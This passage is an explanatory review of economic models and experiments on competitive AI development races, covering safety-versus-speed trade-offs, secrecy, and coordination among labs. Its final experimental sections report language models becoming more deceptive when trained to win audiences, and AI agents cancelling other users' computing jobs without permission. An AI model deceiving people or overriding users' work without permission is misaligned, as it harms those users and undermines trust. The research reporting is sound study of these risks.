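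In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modified the 2013 model for a race between two states, so that a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. A state whose score is *d* higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If *m* is 0, each state is equally likely to win, and as *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

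If two equally capable states have *e* = 1, one that lowers its safety by ε raises its chance of winning by *m*ε/4. Winning is worth *s*, so this adds *ms*ε/4 to its expected payoff. The extra risk subtracts ε/2, since the state wins half the time. The gain and loss balance when *s* = 2/*m*.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a state 0.1 ahead wins | Safety chosen by two equal states |
|---|---|---|
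| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.1 |
| No limit (the 2013 model) | 100% | 0 |

Equal rivals are certain to cause a disaster in the 2013 model, but they are perfectly safe if luck matters enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. In less decisive races, public knowledge is still harmful when it reveals that a race is close, but this harm is outweighed by the benefit of showing weak states that they are too far behind for gambling to help. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

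In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous kind when *m* reaches 6. At that value a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, so the original warning can apply even when a small lead doesn't guarantee a win. Under the correction, the warning depends on how much a small lead raises the chance of winning, and anyone deciding whether AI companies should reveal their progress would need to know that.

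The historical evidence is mixed. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had learned it was ahead, with 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that reliable Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. Yet the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead.

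Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out in a summary of their research that top AI labs regularly published results on capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. Their behavior fits a race in which luck matters, but it could also be explained by low enmity between labs or by concern about customers and regulators.

They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a state may do harm with a failed test and then lose. This makes the race more dangerous because each state's own care protects it less, so it takes less care.

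### Making the prize less sudden

A race can also be less winner-takes-all because racers earn something along the way. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, with a small reward in each round and a large prize at the end. Racers who skip precautions move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their earnings, and racers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. In one example, each round is worth 4 and the final prize is 10,000. Over 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 per round, and most racers come to skip precautions even at a 60% risk of disaster. Over a million rounds, it averages 0.01 per round, and careful racers do better at the same risk. The pattern holds for two racers and for several.

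Racers could also agree to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to the 2013 model. Each company promises to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, provided that all the others promise too. A company that loses the race still gets something it values, which has the same effect as reducing enmity.

If μ = *e* = 1 and capabilities are public, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 when the companies pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits. The risk of disaster drops from 67% to 42% with two companies, and from 83% to 67% with five. Five companies that share half the prize are about as safe as two that compete for all of it. If the companies value the donated money only half as much as their own, the risk with two companies falls only to 52%.

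Bova and colleagues find that companies have the most to gain from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous, and that companies rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. But the researchers acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money, so the other companies would have to believe that somebody could still make the winner pay.

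## What the 2026 models of competing AI companies add

In the 2013 model, a team just picks a level of safety. For real AI companies, safety takes chips, money and staff that they could use to go faster, and they can change pace in response to each other. Economists published three models in 2026 that add these features. In all three, a catastrophe ruins every company, whichever one causes it.

### Splitting one pool among more firms

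*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety makes disaster less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause disaster when it arrives.

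A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. In it, each dollar spent on speed is a lottery ticket for the prize. An extra ticket helps a firm only when it would otherwise have lost, which is half the time with two equal firms and four times out of five with five. The probability that a firm's AI is safe is proportional to its safety spending, and spending half the whole pool would make safety certain. A safe AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it, and every firm loses 1 in a catastrophe.

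| Equal firms | Share of the pool spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Value of AGI to the firm that builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 64% | −0.27 |
| 5 | 29% | 71% | −0.43 |

Most of the extra danger in this example comes from the division itself, because the firms don't share their safety work. If three firms still spent only 20% on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. The shift towards speed adds the last three percentage points.

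Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find that above a critical number of firms, which is three in the example, AGI has a negative expected payoff even for the firm that builds it, yet the firms still race. With four firms, the expected payoff is −0.27 for a firm that builds AGI and −0.64 for a firm whose rival builds it. Every firm would prefer the payoff of 0 it would get if nobody built AGI, but no firm can bring that about alone. Dziuda said in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that firms can time, and calls the conditions that produce that result the "suicide region".

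This helps explain why the heads of some AI companies spend billions on building AI while warning about it and asking for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that they may want a rule because it would bind their rivals as well. By the arithmetic in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, each of the four firms in the example would keep to a pause if the others did, but the difficulty is that they have already started racing.

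Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer below the critical number and more dangerous above it, probably because firms value delay differently in the two cases. If AGI is worth having, a firm loses by waiting. But a rich firm will get there soon anyway, so putting even more resources into speed saves it little time, and it can put more into safety instead. If AGI is worth less than nothing, a firm benefits from delay and has some reason to go slowly. Once its rivals are rich enough to finish soon regardless, its own restraint delays AGI very little, so it speeds up too.

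A limit on chips could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A merger does both, since it leaves fewer firms, each with a larger budget. The researchers also see merit in a cautious government project and in a firm credibly committing to go slowly. They expect the firm's competitors to respond to that commitment by slowing down.

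### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule that limits every lab. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its chips to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% of the chips go to safety research, and the rest serve customers.

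More capable models are more dangerous, but safety research steadily adds knowledge that reduces the danger. A slower lab therefore knows more when it reaches each dangerous stage, although it also spends longer there. Gan calls the net benefit of another month's delay by all the labs the value of a month, *V*. If *V* is 1%, that delay lowers the total hazard by 0.01. *V* is smaller at slower speeds, and a lab slows down only until *V* falls to a certain hurdle, so a lab with a high hurdle stays fast.

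To find the hurdle, suppose there are *N* equal labs and one of them considers finishing a month later.

1. It has to wait for its money. This costs a share *r* of its value, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month.
2. It is less likely to win the prize of commercial leadership. This costs κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here κ measures how sensitive the prize is to speed, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry will be worth. The fraction (*N* − 1)/*N* appears for the same reason as in the lottery, since a lab can only take wins from its rivals.
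3. It makes a catastrophe less likely. But only one lab of the *N* has slowed down, so the hazard falls by only *V*/*N*.

The lab accepts the delay if the benefit in step 3 is at least as large as the two costs. Multiplying everything by *N* gives the condition

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Under a common rule, the labs wait together. The hazard drops by the full *V* and no lab falls behind in the contest for the prize, so they accept the delay whenever *V* ≥ *r*.

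Gan uses three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which puts the racing hurdle at about 8.3% a month, 33 times the 0.25% hurdle under a common rule. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points in both cases. Another 0.5 points come from the hazard externality, the danger that a lab's speed creates for the others and that the lab therefore ignores. A lab that waits alone bears the whole burden of waiting, while its two rivals share the extra safety without slowing down. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

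| | Share of chips used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, prize half as sensitive to speed | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
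| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 95% in the first row is the model's maximum, since the other 5% goes to safety. The unrestricted common rule nearly stops capability research while safety research continues, but the takeoff period is only about four times as long because the supply of chips doubles every six months whatever the labs do.

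### Fewer labs or a smaller advantage for the first

Removing one of three labs cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53% and the hurdle to 5%. Keeping all three labs but making the prize half as sensitive to speed cuts the chance to 49% and the hurdle to 4.5%. By the same formula, reducing that sensitivity, κ, by about 43% would do as much as removing a lab.

In Gan's main case, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, which falls to 44% if κ is halved. κ might be low in a market where customers can easily switch to a better model later. The comparison doesn't show that lowering κ would be easier than arranging a merger, and Gan doesn't say how to halve it.

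He also holds the prize fixed when he changes the number of labs, although a merger might change both. Suppose that going from three labs to two made the contest more decisive. If κ rose by about 72%, the formula would return the two labs to the old hurdle of 8.3% and the risk to 75%. A year's lead would then multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 4.7, up from 2.5. So a merger could leave the danger unchanged if it also led the two remaining labs to believe that whoever came first would keep the market.

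### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's inputs are illustrative. The three companies, the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend 50% of their chips on capability research. The model therefore can't be evidence that the prize drives real labs. It shows that impatience and the hazard externality would be too weak to explain labs racing this fast despite so much danger, because together they produce a hurdle of only 0.75%.

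The share of the danger that comes from the prize also depends on which force is removed first. In Gan's model, removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards brings only 39% of the improvement. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will take three times as much risk for the same prize. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest brings 65% of the improvement.

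Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 before. The hurdle under racing is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The contest's average share of the improvement falls to 44%, so the hazard externality now accounts for slightly more of it than the prize does.

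The calibration fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would then push labs past 50%, leaving nothing for the prize to explain. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those answers also cover futures in which AI develops slowly, so the same researchers would presumably give a higher figure for a full-speed takeoff. But someone who thinks even a fast takeoff is fairly safe can't use this model to attribute the race to the prize.

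### One careful lab

If one of the three labs slows to the pace that a common rule would set, and the other two remain free to choose, those two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from binding all three. If the careful lab slows only part of the way, to 10%, its rivals slow only to 46% and the chance of catastrophe is 68%. A common rule at 10% would lower it to 52%.

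Rivals might even speed up when one lab holds back. They then have a better chance of winning and so more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages them to slow down. But they are also in a more even contest with each other, so each month counts for more. For a small amount of restraint, Gan finds that the first effect is stronger when the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab is worth without it. This is always true with two labs. The threshold is three times with three labs, which is the ratio Gan assumes, and fifteen times with five. The hope that competitors will answer a credible commitment by slowing down is therefore most reasonable when there are only two labs.

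### Sharing discoveries

In the 2013 model, telling the teams who was ahead usually made the race more dangerous. Gan instead considers a case in which every lab immediately publishes its discoveries about capabilities. All the labs then have the same knowledge and none can get ahead, so speed no longer helps any of them win the prize. The hazard externality also disappears, because one lab's research moves all the labs forward and so spreads the benefits of its speed as widely as the dangers. The racing hurdle drops to *r*, and the labs slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to.

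This works only if publication is complete and instant. A delay gives the publishing lab a head start. With Gan's κ, a four-month lead, such as OpenAI's o1 had over DeepSeek, would still multiply a lab's odds by about 1.35. Labs could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what the others publish. The catastrophe in the model is an AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, so the model leaves out people who might use published methods to do deliberate harm. Gan presents the result as a benchmark, but it matters to the argument about concentrated power because the labs stop racing without a merger or a ruler.

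### Audits that leave speed free

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI, and each lab would still gain as much from speed, so in the model the accord doesn't slow the race. Requiring the audits by law wouldn't change this.

The audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its chips, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would offset part of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, because safer models make moving fast less risky. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk to 63% if labs kept their old speed, but they would speed up, leaving it at 66%.

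Gan stresses that a common rule would do much more, lowering the risk to 4% with the same 25% devoted to safety. But in the model, removing one of the three labs has about the same effect as a fall from 75% to 54%, so if audits led to five times as much safety research, they would reduce risk about as much as a merger. The model doesn't cover whether audits would lead to that much research, or how well auditors spot problems.

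### Whether another lab makes the others hurry

For the main results, Gan assumes that the labs divide a fixed amount of hazard among them. If a fourth lab joins three others and they all keep the same pace, the total hazard stays the same and each lab's share falls from a third to a quarter. Each lab then has less reason to slow down, which explains nearly all of the increase in the hurdle. A lab's gain from finishing a month sooner barely changes. With Gan's numbers, it is 2.5% of the lab's value with two labs, 2.75% with three and 2.7% with four.

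Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. The hurdle is then about 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. A fourth lab makes the others slightly less hasty, so the share of chips that labs spend on capability research can fall as labs join. The total risk still rises with each extra lab in his calculations, which go up to five, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

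In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, written a year before he co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Polborn (2025) found that two is the worst number of competitors. In that model, all players use the technology and the most reckless one alone determines the danger, so a player bears the full risk of being slightly more reckless than the rest. With more players, a slight advantage is less likely to decide who wins, so each player is less tempted to be reckless. Polborn's formula implies that two is the worst number whenever a player values winning less than it fears the catastrophe.

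These results differ because they rest on different assumptions about where the danger comes from. For the loss of control that Gan has in mind, assuming a fixed danger for each lab seems more natural, since existing labs' models don't become safer when another lab opens. The case for fewer labs would then depend less on making the remaining labs race less and more on having fewer projects that could go wrong.

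### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

The labs in Gan's model choose one pace and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold advances steadily as safety research and public institutions improve, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. Neither firm faces any risk while both stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time. Fudenberg and Koh ask when the firms will keep pace with the threshold without a government forcing them to.

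Suppose a firm racing at top speed increases its own profits by 20% a year and reduces its rival's by 10%, and the threshold moves at half that speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety, they grow by 5%. Racing together thus adds 5 percentage points of growth. A firm that slows to the threshold's speed while its rival races gives up 10 points. To keep the example simple, let the risk be the same every year that a firm is above the threshold. There are three possibilities:

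- If the risk is below 5% a year, the firms race. Even together they would rather have the extra growth than the extra safety.
- If it is between 5% and 10%, either outcome can last. Each firm keeps pace with safety if the other does and races if the other races, as in the assurance game.
- If it is above 10%, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Keeping pace with safety is still an equilibrium.

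*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) similarly finds that cooperation between two countries becomes more stable when the perceived risks of hurrying outweigh the advantage of being first.

Even the lowest level of risk is high by ordinary standards. At 4% a year the two firms would race, and the chance of disaster within 20 years would be about 55%. They accept this because they count only their own lost profits. Faster progress on safety helps, since the firms then give up less growth to keep pace with it. If the threshold moved at 90% of top speed, the boundaries in the example would fall from 5% and 10% to 1% and 2%.

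In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, cooperation also requires the leader to hold back while its rival catches up, and then both move forward with safety. If the leader is too far above the threshold when it considers stopping, it keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Firms that would have cooperated at the start may therefore refuse later.

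### What secrecy does to restraint

The firms in the middle range hold back because each knows that cheating would start a race. That threat deters cheating less if a firm can hide what it has built. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and releasing it, and a rival learns of the model only at its release. A firm can race in secret during the delay, and its lead is too large to close by the time its rival responds.

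The longest delay that cooperation can survive depends on the risk. In the example above, if the firms discount future profits by 15% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest delay at which both firms still hold back |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They never do |
| 5.1% | 2.4 months |
| 5.5% | 1 year |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

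The exact lengths mean little because the inputs are invented, but small differences in risk matter a great deal near the lower boundary. When firms can hide their progress, a race is a possible equilibrium at any level of risk, even above 10% a year, where constant racing would otherwise be ruled out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from admitting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, who would track unreleased models and shorten the delay.

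Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is less encouraging about faster detection. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm wants everyone to stop but prefers not to stop first. If each firm is slow enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because the rival will soon see it and can follow. But it also means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. When the firms are moderately confident that their rival is rational, speeding up detection can destroy an agreement to stop together, and stopping can become possible again only when detection is very fast. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verifying research slows the race at first but makes its final stage less stable.

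### Coordination and the last firm standing

In all three 2026 models, companies can race even when they would all be better off going slower together. The models also give some support to the case for fewer racers. In Gan's model, a single lab would face the same hurdle, *r*, as labs under a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves matters in some circumstances.

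The models differ on whether competing companies need an authority over them. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms can sometimes hold back without outside enforcement. The results differ largely because Gan's labs choose their speed only once and can't respond to cheating, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can start racing as soon as they notice it. Fudenberg and Koh's result weakens the case for a central authority if the risk is high enough and rivals can see each other's work. Since their model has only two firms, it doesn't show how well the threat of racing would work among five.

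None of the three models covers how the last remaining firm might use its power. In each, the catastrophe is an accident that the winner would also want to avoid, so a monopolist that used AGI to dominate everyone else would count as a success. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint value also ignores harm to the public, much as the sole owner of the fish farms ignored the town downstream.

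The models also leave out most of what customers do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines businesses that build on an AI company's systems and lose money when those systems are unsafe. In its model, competition among these businesses generally increases investment in safety. The model omits catastrophic risk, so it doesn't contradict the other three, but it suggests that some kinds of competition help with everyday safety.

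The power labs expect the winner to have also affects how fast they race. In Gan's main case, the prize is half of the industry's value, and a losing lab still has a viable business. If labs expected the winner to drive the others out, they would see the prize as a larger share of that value. When the prize is three quarters of the industry's value, three labs race as fast as the model allows and the chance of catastrophe is 81%, the same as with four labs in the main case.

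## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Experiments in which volunteers run imaginary companies give some idea of whether larger groups could hold back as Fudenberg and Koh's two firms do.

### Holding back in groups of two to five

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) compared markets with two, three, four and five firms in *Two are few and four are many*. Volunteers played the firms and chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Each group stayed together for 25 rounds and could not talk. The firms earned most as a group if they all kept output low, but each could earn more by producing extra while the others held back. Customers lose when firms all hold back, and regulators call it collusion, but the firms face the same problem as labs that would all rather slow down.

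Some pairs held back production. Groups of three mostly produced about as much as in the Nash equilibrium. Groups of four and five never held back, and some produced so much that hardly any profit remained.

An invented example shows how the temptation to cheat grows. Suppose the price is $120 minus the number of units sold, and production costs nothing. The firms' combined earnings are highest, at $3,600, when they sell 60 units in total. The last column shows how likely another round must be to make cheating unprofitable, if the other firms respond by producing the equilibrium amount in every later round.

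| Firms | Profit each if all hold back | Profit from cheating once | Gain from cheating | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,800 | $2,025 | 12.5% | 53% |
| 3 | $1,200 | $1,600 | 33% | 57% |
| 4 | $900 | $1,406 | 56% | 61% |
| 5 | $720 | $1,296 | 80% | 64% |

This calculation implies that five firms need only a little more patience than two to keep limiting production. The volunteers' restraint weakened more as the number of firms grew than this would suggest, perhaps because a firm can punish a cheater only by producing more, which also hurts the firms that didn't cheat.

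Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, pooled earlier experiments and ran two of their own with 368 participants. Restraint declined as the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four. More practice doesn't seem to fix this for larger groups. Earlier researchers had found that groups slowly learned to hold back over 1,200 rounds. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment, pairs learned to hold back, but no group of four did so permanently.

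Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, let some firms talk to each other, and profits rose whatever the number of firms. The gain was largest in medium-sized groups, presumably because pairs could often collude without talking and large groups struggled to collude even when they could talk.

These experiments are good evidence that the number of firms matters in itself, because the researchers varied that number and nobody had authority over any of the firms. They suggest that two AI labs would find it easier than four to keep to an unwritten limit while competing for customers. They are harder to apply to a race for a single prize, because the volunteers shared a market, where a cheater took some extra sales and then everyone played again. Executives also might not behave like volunteers. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*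 reports that pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but that the difference wasn't statistically significant among managers.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play rival companies in an AI race. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them a step and a half and earned them more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

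Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Under these rules, a player in a nine-round race against a rival who never took a risk could expect to earn the following number of points:

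| Maximum risk | Never unsafe | Unsafe once | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

A single unsafe choice could win the whole prize at little risk, even in the most dangerous version of the game. The game therefore shares the sharp cutoff of *Racing to the Precipice*, where a tiny reduction in safety can decide the race.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's earlier choice among six gambles would predict how often that player chose unsafe development. Neither of these main predictions held. Among the 338 people in the final analysis, players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and 64% of the time in the 10% version, which the researchers added later. Behavior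 at 60% and 90% may have been so similar partly because being slightly reckless earned almost as much reward in both.

The clearest other pattern was that players tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. In a simple regression, the opponent's last move had a coefficient of 0.86, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. In the most detailed version, the coefficient was 0.61 (*p* = 0.002) for players who had just chosen safe development themselves. But in a model that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, it fell to 0.28 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent response to the opponent may therefore come from pairing two reckless people by chance.

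The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% (a coefficient of −0.30, *p* = 0.048). Without a control for the player's choice in the first round, the coefficient was −0.24 and not significant. For players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to take another risk. The effect of being behind is hard to isolate partly because players got ahead by taking risks, so the leaders included some of the most reckless people.

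Every race had two players, a prize of the same size and no authority over the players, so the experiment can't show whether a third racer, a smaller prize or a regulator would have made a difference. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments in which people often took greater risks when more of the reward went to the winner. In their own game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, unlike the shared catastrophes in the 2026 models.

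The stakes were also tiny, and the players didn't have to persuade a board or answer to a regulator. The result most likely to carry over to companies is that racers respond to what their rivals do, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. But more than half of the players' choices were unsafe, even though they learned their opponent's choice after every round.

### Training models to please an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, which takes its title from Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and another AI, playing 20 different people, chose between them. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages and, in one version of the training, on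 the audience's reasons as well. Each trained model then competed with its untrained version, while a separate AI checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation.

The version that included the audience's reasons gave these results:

| Setting | Model | Win rate against its untrained self | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
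| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, but often from a low base. Llama's sales pitches became 14% more likely to misrepresent the product, which amounts to about three extra pitches in a thousand. El and Zou pair this 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales in their abstract, although the two figures come from different training methods. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose much more, by 189%.

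The trained version of Llama was also more persuasive to people. When El and Zou showed volunteers product descriptions by the trained and untrained versions, the volunteers preferred the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

More success didn't always require more deception. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had an age, an income and similar details but no biography. The models' success rose about as much as before or more. Disinformation in the election messages didn't increase on average, but misrepresentation in sales still did.

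This is better evidence about the prize than about the number of competitors. In training, the audience compared two messages from the same model, so a monopolist that wanted to sell more could have trained its model the same way. The training rewarded the audience's approval and didn't penalize deception, and telling the models to be truthful didn't make up for this. Real companies risk lawsuits and lost customers if they lie, so they have reasons for restraint that these models lacked.

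El and Zou also came across a small example of authority when they tried to train one of OpenAI's models. The company's service rejected the job because it involved election content, though it had no comparable block on sales or social media. When many rivals depend on one supplier, that supplier can enforce a rule on all of them at once. But El and Zou could still train Qwen and Llama on election messages, because anyone can download those models.

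### One agent for everyone or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested more directly whether it helps to put one party in charge, using AI agents whose users all need the same limited resource. In one task, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Either a single agent handles everyone's requests, or each researcher has a separate agent and the agents can message each other.

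Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better as a single agent in every task:

| Task | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Merging code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic | Success rate | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth task, which involved group food orders and trips, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team did.

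Larger teams scored lower, which Paliskara and colleagues link to agents that started late or never acted, and especially to spending on jobs that were never finished. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted on the computing budget fell from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. The large teams had different jobs and budgets from the small ones, so size may not explain the whole decline.

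Some agents did fight over the budget. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per session, while Opus 5 never did. Sessions with this interference usually produced more total value than those without it. An agent that seizes control can therefore raise total value while harming the users whose work it cancels, and anyone scoring sessions only by total value would count that as a success.

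Paliskara and colleagues then tried to improve the teams. For the computing budget, they added a leader with no jobs of its own, which helped teams of every size, even when the leader could only give advice. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams with a leader beat the single agent when there were four or eight users, but not sixteen.

Clear rules sometimes worked as well as a leader. In the coding task, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they all knew the release manager's priorities. At the clinic, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95% when the agents were told to book urgent patients for the same day and to act on information from other callers. The single agent's rate was 84%.

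Giving one agent sole control of the checkout hardly helped with the group orders. Agents often placed an order before reading a message with someone's request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed sessions, 46% succeeded without any change and 47% with one agent in control. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%.

The experiment supports central authority when nobody is setting priorities, but it also shows that a common rule can serve the same purpose. The single agent probably did better than a government or merged company would, because it had no interests of its own and users had no reason to hide anything from it. The separate agents competed for resources, but there was no prize for finishing first, and none of them could gain lasting power over the others.

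### Teams with nobody responsible for safety

Safety can suffer even without competition. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine that shared its goals. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the two least capable.

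Members of a team tended to leave safety to someone else. They were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem when they noticed it. On average across the models, the single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team's. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points.

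They tried several ways of organising the team, with these average gains over the original team:

| Change | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| A written safety document from the manager | 15 points |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and safety document | 32 points |

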